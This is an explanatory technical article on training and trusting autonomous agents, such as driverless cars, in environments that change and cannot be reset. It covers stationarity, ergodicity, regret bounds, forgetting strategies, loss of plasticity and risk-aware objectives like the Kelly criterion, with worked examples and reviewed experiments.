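# Building and trusting autonomous agents in a world that changes and cannot be rerun

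## Stationarity and ergodicity, and what they allow a designer to assume

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a driverless car and a program that edits a company's live database. Engineers mostly train and test such systems under two assumptions about the environment. Stationarity means that the environment follows the same probabilities at all times. Ergodicity can mean either that the agent can get from any situation to any other, or that the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Real roads satisfy neither assumption for long. They flood and ice over, councils repaint the lanes, and a car that has gone off a bridge cannot return to its earlier situation.

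### A car on a road

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). For a car on a two-lane road, the *state* at each time step includes its position, its speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and whether the road is wet. The car takes an *action*, such as braking or steering left, and moves to a new state. The new state depends partly on chance, since the same pressure on the brake can stop the car sooner at some times than at others. The car also receives a *reward*, a number the designer uses to grade what happened, such as one point per metre of progress and minus a million for hitting someone. An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It is called "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened before.

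A *policy* is the rule the car uses to pick an action based on what it has observed. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for a high-reward policy by trial and error when nobody knows P beforehand. Once the policy is fixed, the states follow one another with set probabilities, in a sequence called a Markov chain.

A *run* is one sequence of interaction with no resets. A designer can start a million runs at the same junction in a simulator, but a car on the road has only one run, which lasts from when it leaves the factory until it is scrapped.

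### Stationarity

An MDP is stationary if its transition probabilities and rewards are the same at every time step. In a stationary model of driving, braking at 50 km/h on dry asphalt gives the same distribution of stopping distances in March as in October. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call stationarity a foundational assumption of sequential decision-making, often reasonable but "seldom true in practice".

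They sort changes by cause. Passive change comes from outside causes such as frost or roadworks. Active change comes from the agent's own past actions, and hybrid change mixes the two. Their toy example of active change is a robot that does a daily task by either walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, so both gaits earn a little less the next day. A learning method that attributes the wear to outside causes will choose running every day, because running earns more than walking on any given day, and so it will make the wear worse. A fleet of cars can also cause active change by congesting a shortcut that every car has learned.

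Statisticians use "stationary" slightly differently, for a series of measurements whose distribution stays the same over time. In reinforcement learning, as Chandak and colleagues point out, the word refers to a fixed environment, so any given policy has a constant expected performance. The difference matters when reading a log, because a car that is still learning produces a drifting series of rewards even on a road that has not changed.

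### The two meanings of ergodicity

For safety, the most important meaning of ergodicity is reachability. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if, for every pair of states s and s′, some policy leads from s to s′ with probability 1. Informally, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A state or set of states that the agent cannot leave is a *trap*, and a single trap makes the MDP non-ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present reachability as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

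The other meaning concerns averages. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of averaging the reward that a fixed policy earns. The first averages over infinitely many parallel agents at a given time step, and the second averages over an infinitely long run of one agent. The reward process is ergodic if the two averages are equal. Under the paper's strict definition, they must be equal at every time step, which in effect requires the system to start in its steady state. A looser, asymptotic definition requires them to agree only in the long run.

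A theorem in the same paper shows that, with finitely many states, a fixed policy and stationary probabilities, the long-run averages are equal if the chain has a single recurrent class and no fixed cycle. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once inside, and within which it keeps returning to every state. Under these conditions, the probabilities of being in each state settle into the same fixed distribution from any starting point, so the average over many cars at a late time step tends to the mean reward under that distribution. By a law of large numbers for Markov chains, each single car's average over its own long run tends to the same mean.

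The clause about cycles rules out an agent like a van that alternates between depot and harbour, spending one step at each. If a thousand such vans start at the depot together, all of them are back there at every even step. The average across the vans at step t therefore keeps alternating, although each van's average over time converges. Baumann and colleagues consider the clause a mild restriction, because a single state where the agent sometimes stays for an extra step is usually enough to break the cycle.

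Neither meaning of ergodicity implies the other. A city of two districts joined by a bridge is ergodic in the sense of reachability, because every street is reachable by some policy. But a policy that never crosses the bridge has two recurrent classes, so a car's long-run average depends on the district in which it started. The average over a fleet spread across both districts may then differ from the long-run average of every car in it.

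The reverse case is worse. Suppose a policy eventually puts the car into a ditch, wherever it starts, and the car can never get out. The ditch is then the only recurrent class, both long-run averages equal the reward for lying in a ditch, and the theorem's condition holds. Baumann and colleagues list inescapable states like this among the things that break ergodicity. That is correct under their strict definition, because the fleet still earns something early on, but such a state need not break ergodicity under the asymptotic definition. A safety case that relies on ergodicity therefore has to state which definition it uses.

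Crossing stationarity with reachability gives four kinds of environment:

| | Every state reachable again | Some states are traps |
|---|---|---|
| **Stationary** | Parking practice on an empty private lot: a stalled engine costs a minute, and the lot is the same tomorrow | A mountain road with an unfenced drop: the drop never moves, and going over it ends the run |
| **Non-stationary** | A commute through shifting roadworks: yesterday's best route may be today's worst, but a wrong turn costs only time | A low road beside a river that floods: last week's safe crossing can sweep the car away today |

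*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) observes that much of reinforcement learning studies only ergodic MDPs, which belong in the left-hand column, and proves that a learner's prospects outside that column are bleak. On the mountain road, a designer can survey the drop once and rely on the map. In the roadworks, the agent can relearn as it goes. Neither remedy works on the river road, because the old map may be wrong and finding out by trial may destroy the car. A driverless car in ordinary service belongs in the same cell as the river road.

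### Change that is only a hidden variable

Whether an environment counts as stationary depends on what the state includes. Suppose a car needs more than 30 metres to stop in 2% of its summer braking manoeuvres and 20% of its winter ones. If the state leaves out the season, the probability of a long stop drifts through the year. Including the season makes that probability constant within each season. Another driver's intention matters in the same way, but over a shorter time. If the state leaves out intention, an oncoming car about to turn across the lane is indistinguishable from one going straight at the same position and speed, so a single state appears to have erratic consequences.

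The standard model for such cases is the *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent receives observations that depend on a state it cannot fully see. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that an agent may face non-stationarity because its own perception of the state is imperfect, even when the physics has not changed. Dirt building up on a camera lens would have this effect.

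Researchers have also built models for particular kinds of hidden variable. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) describes the hidden-mode MDP, in which the environment occasionally switches among a few modes, each with its own probabilities. Every hidden-mode MDP has an equivalent partially observable MDP. The hidden-mode model suits seasons well but not other learning agents, because the modes would have to cover the enormous number of policies those agents might adopt, and the mode may change constantly as they learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists non-stationarity first among the difficulties of multi-agent learning.

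Whether a process looks stationary to an agent depends as much on what the agent remembers as on what it senses. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, connects this to the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world always contains more useful information than a bounded agent can represent. A process may be regular to an observer who knows its complete history and still look non-stationary to an agent that keeps only a compressed summary. The same street can therefore look stationary to one autonomous car and non-stationary to another with different sensors and memory.

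Chandak and colleagues grant that any source of change can be folded into an unobserved state, which makes the model stationary. But the enlarged state then includes the condition of the whole world at a given date, and no policy leads back to an earlier date. Their example is public health, which has one long history that nobody can rewind. Enlarging the state is therefore useful only when the hidden variable returns to earlier values. Winter recurs, so logs from five past winters bear on the next one. Electric scooters arrived on the pavement only once, and logs from before then contain nothing about them, however one defines the state.

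### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open their paper with an example that can be worked out by hand. A robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and goes through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, ending all its future deliveries. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd.

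A completed trip earns 90 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. If a fatal trip earns nothing, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points, so a designer who compares average points per trip chooses the direct route through the crowd.

If one robot keeps taking the direct route, it survives n trips with probability 0.99ⁿ. Its expected total is 90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). The safe route yields 80n over n trips.

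| Trips | Chance of surviving the direct route | Expected total, direct | Total, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 22 | 80% | 1,767 | 1,760 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

From the 23rd trip on, the safe route's total is higher than the direct route's average total. The direct route cannot earn more than 8,910 points on average, however long the robot's assignment, and the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

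The average per trip favours the wrong route because it is calculated as if every trip began with a fresh robot. The problem is not expected value as such, since the expected total over a whole working life favours the right route once that life exceeds 22 trips. In the coin-toss game that Baumann and colleagues analyse next, however, even the expected total is misleading.

Operating records can hide the problem. The 37% of robots that survive 100 direct trips through the crowd have each earned 9,000 points, more than any robot on the safe route, so a manager who reviews only the robots still in service will conclude that the direct route is better. A tester who sends 100 new robots through the crowd once each has the same 37% chance of seeing no losses.

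Much also depends on what the designer counts as part of the system. If the owner can replace each lost robot, destruction is no longer a trap for the business, and the direct route is better as long as a replacement costs less than 910 points (the advantage of 9.1 points per trip, divided by the 1% chance of needing a replacement). Buying spares restores reachability for the fleet but not for the individual robot, and it cannot undo the harm when a driverless car hits a pedestrian.

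### What each assumption is worth

If an environment is stationary, old data about it stays valid. A braking record from ten years ago counts for as much as yesterday's, so the designer's evidence accumulates without going out of date. Chandak and colleagues warn that without stationarity, the average of a policy's past results may not indicate its future results, even when the same policy produced all the data. If the environment can change arbitrarily, it may be impossible to predict anything useful. They therefore assume that the environment changes but the way it changes stays fixed. This assumption is weaker than stationarity, but a designer must still justify it for the road in question.

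Reachability means that an agent can recover from its mistakes, so it can learn by trial and error. Moldovan and Abbeel explain that this allows an exploration method to work by simply favouring states that it has rarely visited. Reachability also supports mathematical guarantees. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites one for *regret*, the reward that an agent loses compared with a reference policy, here the best one. For ergodic MDPs with S states and A actions, regret after t steps grows no faster than about d × S × √(A × t), where d, the diameter, measures how many steps it takes on average to get from one state to any other. Because √t grows more slowly than t, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The bound gives no guarantee if there is even one trap, because a trap makes the diameter infinite.

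A designer does not strictly need full reachability. Baumann and colleagues point to a milder condition, that every state be *escapable*, meaning that the agent can leave it and reach the states among which the best policy moves. A car needs a way out of every situation that its learning may lead it into, but it need not be able to return to every lay-by where it has stopped. People who learn dangerous skills often arrange such a way out for themselves. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, a driver who wants to master snow first drives slowly to a wide open space and only starts pushing the limits there.

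If the average over many cars equals the average over time for one car, testing a thousand cars for one day can stand in for testing one car for a thousand days, and a car can be approved without waiting for the longer test. Conventional methods for evaluating a policy from recorded data rely on similar assumptions. According to Chandak and colleagues, they assume either that one can reset a stationary environment and sample many runs from the same start, or that a continuing process has reached a steady state from which to sample. A simulator is built to allow resets, but a city cannot be reset and does not settle into a steady state.

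Leike's thesis gives an early account of the gap between the two settings, using the example of DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. For the agent, losing an Atari game is just a move back to the starting state, from which it can always play the same game again. Because the restart makes every state reachable again, the agent has no strong incentive to be careful. In the real world, a robot that drives off a cliff may be too badly damaged to learn from the mistake. Leike adds that some mistakes, such as crossing the street at the wrong time, allow no training examples at all. Humans avoid them through reflexes and upbringing, but the algorithms of 2016 learned about bad states only by visiting them.

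An Atari game is also stationary, because every restart loads the same code. Leike's list of problems that DQN leaves unsolved does not include change over time as a separate item, but it does include partial observability, which covers change if one treats the date as a hidden variable.

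## Learning while the environment changes

A designer who expects the environment to change must first work out which part will change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of an agent's interaction with its environment that can change independently. For a delivery car, the change could be in the starting state (a new depot), the way sensors turn states into observations (a camera knocked out of line), the way hardware turns the policy into actions (a cheaper chip that rounds numbers more coarsely), the transition probabilities (ice on the road), or the rewards (a new penalty for blocking a bus lane).

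Some changes leave no trace in what an agent observes until it acts. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7. That probability then drops to 0.3, and at the same time the camera image becomes mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so it can't tell that anything has changed until it moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

When a nearby driver becomes more aggressive, the transition probabilities change from the car's point of view, because the same manoeuvre now has different results. Attackers also change tactics in response to the agent. If vandals find a sticker that makes the car misread a stop sign, retraining the car on that sticker gives them a reason to look for another, so past attacks are poor evidence about future ones. The agent's own actions can also cause change, as when the robot wears out its motors by running.

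Run and Ding (2026) also ask how a change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. After a sudden change, such as a new one-way system, old data about the affected streets is misleading from the first day. When the change is gradual, as with tyre wear, last week's braking data is still nearly right. When changes recur, as with the seasons, old data becomes useful again, so a designer who deletes winter data in July will need it in December.

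### One change at a time in a gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues tested how much the type of change matters. They trained agents to reach a goal on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, changed one part of the set-up after episode 250 of 400, and let the agents keep learning. They used three standard algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns from stored experience, while A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learn from runs of their current policy. Each cell below gives the average success rate over the 150 episodes after the change, followed by the final rate.

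| Change | DQN (96% before) | A2C (81% before) | PPO (73% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's view shifts by one cell in each direction | 44%, 61% | 56%, 65% | 76%, 90% |
| Obstacles start to move | 80%, 91% | 59%, 44% | 46%, 40% |
| Agent starts from a different side | 55%, 48% | 72%, 81% | 59%, 62% |
| Rounding of the numbers used to choose actions | 87%, 77% | 82%, 78% | 81%, 83% |
| New reward values | 75%, 68% | 63%, 61% | 68%, 62% |

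No algorithm adapted best to every change. Moving obstacles did the most damage to PPO, while DQN nearly recovered from them. But a one-cell error in DQN's observations more than halved its success rate. DQN's near recovery from moving obstacles also shows that we can't assume its store of old experience will slow its recovery from every change. Calling an agent "robust to change" therefore means little without specifying the change.

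Each result averages only five runs, and Wibowo and colleagues warn that several differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. PPO appears to improve after its view shifts, but it was still learning at episode 250, and a control group whose view did not shift did better. The reported success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can change it by at most two percentage points. The paper measures immediate damage by comparing the success rate just before and just after the change, so this figure cannot exceed two points either and is a poor measure of the first moments after a change, when failures could be dangerous. In this grid, those failures are harmless because an agent that bumps into an obstacle stays where it is.

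### Memory against freshness

Even when the designer knows what is changing, the agent must decide how much of its past data to use. Suppose a car estimates the present road grip by averaging its last w readings. Each reading equals the true grip plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the true grip falls by 0.01 per step as rain sets in.

Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to 1/w. But the readings are on average about w/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the true grip by about 0.01w/2. The expected squared error is therefore roughly

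1/w + (0.01w/2)².

| Readings averaged (w) | Squared error from noise | Squared error from lag | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25 | 5.0 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives w³ = 2/0.01² = 20,000, so the best window is about 27 readings and the typical error is about 0.24. A million more readings would not reduce this error, because the grip changes while the car collects them. If the grip were constant, the car could make the error arbitrarily small by collecting more readings.

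The smallest achievable error is proportional to the cube root of the drift, so halving the error requires the grip to change eight times more slowly. Taking more readings in the same time also reduces the error. If 100 cars on the same stretch have the same grip and pool their readings, the best window shrinks to about six steps and the typical error falls to about 0.05. A designer who knew that the grip would keep falling at a steady rate could remove the lag by fitting a sloping line through the readings. But a line fitted during the rain will slope the wrong way once the rain stops and the road starts to dry.

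### Regret when the best action keeps changing

The same trade-off limits how well an agent can choose actions. The simplest model is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward. A dispatcher who sends a van down one of K routes each morning faces this kind of problem.

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) lets the average reward of each option change over time. It compares the agent with a dynamic oracle, an imaginary player who always picks the option with the highest average reward at that moment. *Dynamic regret* is the expected difference between the oracle's total reward and the agent's. Research on adversaries often uses an easier comparison, with the single option that would have earned the most over the whole period. If route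 A earns 1 point a day in winter and nothing in summer, and route B does the reverse, a dispatcher who matches the best single route still earns only half as much as the oracle.

Regret depends on how much the rewards change. Besbes and colleagues measure this with a *variation budget* V, a cap on the total change over T steps. The change at each step is the largest change in any option's average reward. A route whose average reward drops overnight from 0.9 to 0.4 uses 0.5 of the budget, and so does a route whose average reward falls by 0.005 a day for 100 days.

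They prove that no policy can guarantee a dynamic regret below some constant times

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

In the proof, an opponent divides the T steps into blocks of length L. In each block the opponent picks one option at random and makes it better than the others by about 1/√L. That advantage is just too small for the agent to identify the option reliably before the block ends, so the agent loses about L × 1/√L = √L per block, or T/√L in total. Shorter blocks increase the total loss, but each new block uses about 1/√L of the variation budget V. With T/L blocks, the budget requires T/L^(3/2) ≤ V, so the shortest possible block is about (T/V)^(2/3) steps long. Substituting that length into T/√L gives a loss of about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), leaving out the factor for the number of options.

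With a fixed budget, the average loss per step still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than in a stationary bandit, where a good policy keeps regret to the order of √T. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But if the environment keeps changing at a steady rate v, then V = vT and the bound becomes (Kv)^(1/3) × T. Regret grows in proportion to time, so the average loss per step never shrinks. As with road grip, this loss depends on the cube root of the rate of change.

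Besbes and colleagues checked the growth rates in simulations with two options whose rewards rose and fell in waves. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew as T^0.9, regret grew in proportion to T, slightly faster than the predicted T^0.97.

The bound describes the worst pattern of change that the budget allows. Changes that follow a calendar can be much easier to handle. Earlier work cited by Besbes and colleagues reached regret of order √T when the best option changes only a fixed number of times. A full driving task is no easier than a bandit in general, since a bandit is an MDP with one state. It can be much harder, because a bad choice in a bandit loses only that step's reward and cannot trap the agent.

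### Ways of forgetting

Besbes and colleagues come within a logarithmic factor of their bound by restarting Exp3 from scratch at fixed intervals. Exp3 is an algorithm that picks options at random but favours those that have given high rewards. With two options and 5,000 steps, their formula gives a restart every 157 steps for a variation budget of 3 and every 34 steps for a budget of 30.

A sliding window, as in the grip example, drops the oldest reading each time a new one arrives. Discounting keeps every reading but gives it less weight as it ages. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that restarts, sliding windows and discounting all achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget, so the choice among them depends on practical considerations rather than worst-case theory. A restart suits a change with a known date, such as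 a new traffic law, because the agent can discard everything it learned about the old rule at once. A window or a discount suits gradual drift, and discounting needs less storage because the agent can keep a running total instead of the individual readings.

All of these methods need a setting for how fast to forget, and the right setting depends on how fast the environment changes, which the designer rarely knows. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) addresses this with bandit-over-bandit (BOB), in which a second bandit algorithm chooses the window length based on the rewards from earlier choices. In a simulation where the variation budget grew over time, BOB had much lower regret than the paper's sliding-window algorithm.

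An agent can explore more when its surroundings seem to have changed, instead of forgetting on a schedule. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2026) starts from an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. By the time a change occurs, the agent may have tried the actions it prefers so often that it has almost no incentive to try others. The paper therefore divides the bonus by the likelihood, estimated from recent data, of the transition the agent has just observed. If an action produces a result that is ten times less likely than usual, the bonus becomes ten times larger.

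In tests that included small grid tasks and allocating COVID-19 patients to hospitals, this gave lower regret than the same algorithm without the adjustment. The method suits sudden changes that affect what the agent is already doing. The motivating example also shows a weakness. A robot prefers route B because route A is slippery, but then the weather changes and A becomes better. If B is unchanged, the robot detects nothing unusual there, its bonus stays small, and it may never discover that A has improved. More exploration can also be the wrong response, since a car that suddenly finds the road slippery has good reason to avoid experiments.

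Agents built on large sequence models can adapt without changing their weights, the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. Run and Ding call this in-context reinforcement learning. The model receives a record of recent observations, actions and rewards as part of its input and infers the current conditions from that record. Adapting this way can be quick, and the weights that the tester approved stay the same. The method suits recurring conditions because the designer can store records from earlier winters and retrieve them when it snows.

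The main danger in this approach is a stale record. A longer record is usually better evidence in a fixed environment, but it can mislead an agent after a change. For example, a software agent's record of twenty successful commands that relied on a database's old layout may outweigh the one error message showing that the layout is new. Run and Ding point out that the usual tests, which check whether an agent does better on unfamiliar tasks when its record is longer, cannot reveal this failure. They recommend measuring recovery after a change and planting outdated evidence.

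### Loss of plasticity

Discarding old data helps only if the agent can still learn from new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard neural networks gradually lose this ability, which researchers call *plasticity*. They trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, in a long series of equally difficult tasks. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it learned earlier.

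They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. With standard PPO, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. The learning problem was still non-stationary, because the data the robot learned from kept changing as its behaviour improved.

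Most units in the failing networks had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by penalising large weights and re-randomising a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step, a method they call continual backpropagation. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

Later work has not settled what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) describes the cause as still unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to derive two causal mechanisms. One is a weakening of the gradients, the signals that tell a network how to adjust its weights, and the paper proposes a remedy for it. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, still consider the causal mechanisms not clearly identified.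 They find that in PPO, the randomness of the agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

Agents may also fail for reasons other than lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions of agents learning three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, though, the main cause of failure was unstable learning, which arises because these agents train partly on their own predictions. Combining periodic resets of the network with layer normalisation worked less well than resets alone.

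After a reset, a car's network has to relearn part of its driving. *AltNet* describes an existing workaround, which is to keep several networks and reset one at a time. Most developers avoid this problem. Dohare and colleagues note that in almost all applications, developers freeze the weights before release, and when enough new data has built up, they commonly train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together.

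### The big world hypothesis and training once

The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024, suggests that an agent cannot be trained so broadly that it never needs to learn again. An agent that is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment does better to keep learning what matters where it is now and discard the rest. For example, a self-driving car with limited memory might keep a detailed model of its current district and replace it when it enters the next one, so it would have to keep learning even if the streets never changed.

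In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model the agent as a small program running inside its environment, which is itself a computer able to run any program. However large the agent is, its environment is larger. They prove that such an agent always has limited capacity, and they argue that it does worse if it stops learning. The second conclusion depends on their objective, *interactivity*, which rewards behaviour that grows more complex while staying predictable from past experience. Their experiments measure interactivity by how much lower an agent's error is when it keeps learning than when it stops, so an agent that stops is bound to score badly. This doesn't show that a car would drive badly if it stopped learning. That depends on how fast the roads change and how much the car's training covered.

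*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more optimistic *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that large networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same model of reality. If this is right, an agent trained across a broad enough range of simulated worlds could work in the real one without further learning.

The practical version of this approach is *domain randomisation*, in which the designer varies conditions such as lighting, friction and vehicle weight during training. It has advantages for safety because the agent does not have to learn from mistakes on the road, its weights cannot degrade through further training, and the policy that goes into service is the one the testers examined.

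Its weakness is that the training covers only the kinds of variation the designer thought to include. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for seven methods in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the agents had trained on highways and then stopped learning. SVEA, which trains on artificially altered images, scored about 90 in training (an estimate read off published graphs) and 98 in mildly different weather. It scored 22 in the hardest weather and 3 on unfamiliar road layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Even the best of the seven methods scored only 16 on the new layouts. The results show that varying the appearance of a scene gave little protection against a change in the shape of the road. They do not show that broad training fails, because these agents had never seen a roundabout in training.

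Broad training works better if the agent can tell which of its training conditions it is in. A car that has trained on every level of grip but cannot sense grip has to keep a longer gap than it needs on dry roads or risk a collision on wet ones. If its input includes its recent braking results, it can adjust the gap to suit the road. Training on varied data and adapting in context therefore complement each other, although neither prepares the agent for a kind of change that was missing from training.

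### Whether the agent can adapt in time

An agent that can adapt to a change may still crash before it finishes adapting. Suppose a cloudburst makes the grip in the earlier example fall by 0.1 per step instead of 0.01. The 27-reading window now lags by 1.35. Even the best window, of about six readings, leaves a typical error of about 0.5. If the car's braking margin allows for an error of only 0.4, no window is accurate enough, and the car has to slow down or get better sensors.

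*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns this idea into a rule. The method summarises recent driving as a point in a learned space of traffic conditions and forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance between the two points is the predicted amount the agent will have to adapt. To estimate how much it can adapt, the method considers earlier changes after which the agent brought its rate of safety violations back below a tolerated level within a set time. The estimate is a quantile of the sizes of those changes. When the predicted amount exceeds this estimate, the method lowers the maximum risk allowed for any action. A filter, or *shield*, then replaces actions above that limit with the safest permitted one, or with a conservative fallback if none is permitted. The method also penalises risky actions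 in the reward that the agent learns from.

Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated highway merge where the traffic's density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching. A violation was a collision or a dangerously small gap.

| | Violations in the 1,000 steps after a switch | Violations 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
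| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Shield and learning penalty | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Both versions reduced violations, but the results are weak evidence about how quickly the agents adapted. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows do not isolate recovery from a single change. The unprotected agent's violation rate was almost the same soon after a switch as it was much later, which suggests that the experiment never produced a distinct recovery period. Tomashevskiy also does not fully report how well the agents completed the merge, and an agent can keep its violation rate low by not merging.

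The estimate of capacity is also flawed because it uses only the changes from which the agent recovered. If the agent recovered from one large change but not from nine others of the same size, the method counts only the success and may treat changes of that size as manageable. A designer could correct this by basing the limit on how often the agent recovered from changes of each size.

The method also depends on the forecaster, which gets some warning as traffic builds towards rush hour but none before a water main bursts. If the forecaster misses a change, the predicted demand stays low and the method adds no extra caution. The car must then detect the change as it happens, and must already be driving slowly enough to stay safe until it does.

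## Choosing an objective for an agent that gets only one run

The objective a designer gives an autonomous car affects how cautiously it drives before a change it cannot foresee. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, an average over parallel runs, but each passenger experiences only one run. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, point out that a driving policy could have a high average reward even if half its journeys were very fast and the other half ended in a crash. In some environments, the policy with the highest expected reward ruins nearly every agent that follows it.

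### The coin-toss game

The physicist Ole Peters illustrated the problem in 2019 with a game. An agent starts with 100 points and bets all of them on a fair coin flip each round. Heads increases its points by 50%, and tails reduces them by 40%. The expected gain is 5% a round, so the expected total after n rounds is 100 × 1.05ⁿ points.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 points. Their average is 110.25, as the formula predicts, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Heads and tails come up about equally often over a long run, so wealth shrinks by about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). This is the *time-average growth rate*, the rate at which one agent's wealth changes over a very long run. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is over 13,000 points, but the median agent has about half a point and only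 14% of agents are ahead. After 1,000 rounds, about 1 agent in 7,000 is ahead. Expected wealth keeps rising because the winners' wealth grows faster than their number falls.

Now let the agent stake only a fraction F of its wealth. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F, so in a typical run wealth grows each round by a factor of

√((1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F)) = √(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

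The expression under the root is largest when its derivative, 0.1 − 0.4F, equals zero, so the best stake is 25%. At that stake, wealth grows by a factor of √1.0125, or about 0.6%, a round. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F a round, which is highest when the agent stakes everything, however many rounds it plays.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected change per round | Typical change per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
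|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.62% | about 50,000 |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 75% | +3.75% | −1.9% | 0.0000005 |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% | about 10⁻²¹ |

An agent that maximises the expected *logarithm* of its wealth also stakes 25%. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the average growth across many agents equals the average growth over one long run. This rule is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

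Baumann and colleagues trained PPO on the game with an adjustable stake for 100,000 episodes, then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median agent finished with 0.00025 points, and the mean was 115. A constant stake of about 69% would produce that median, so PPO seems to have staked less than everything but well over the 50% at which growth turns negative. Its training included a few runs with enormous winnings, which made risky stakes look valuable. Such runs are so rare that none appeared in the 100 tests. With a million tests, the mean rose to about 48,000.

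When PPO was instead rewarded for the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median over 100 runs was 5,645 and the mean was 15,883. It beat standard PPO even on the mean, which standard PPO was trained to maximise. It still fell well short of the 50,000 that a steady 25% stake would typically earn, and in some training attempts it got stuck staking nothing.

### Destruction and compounding

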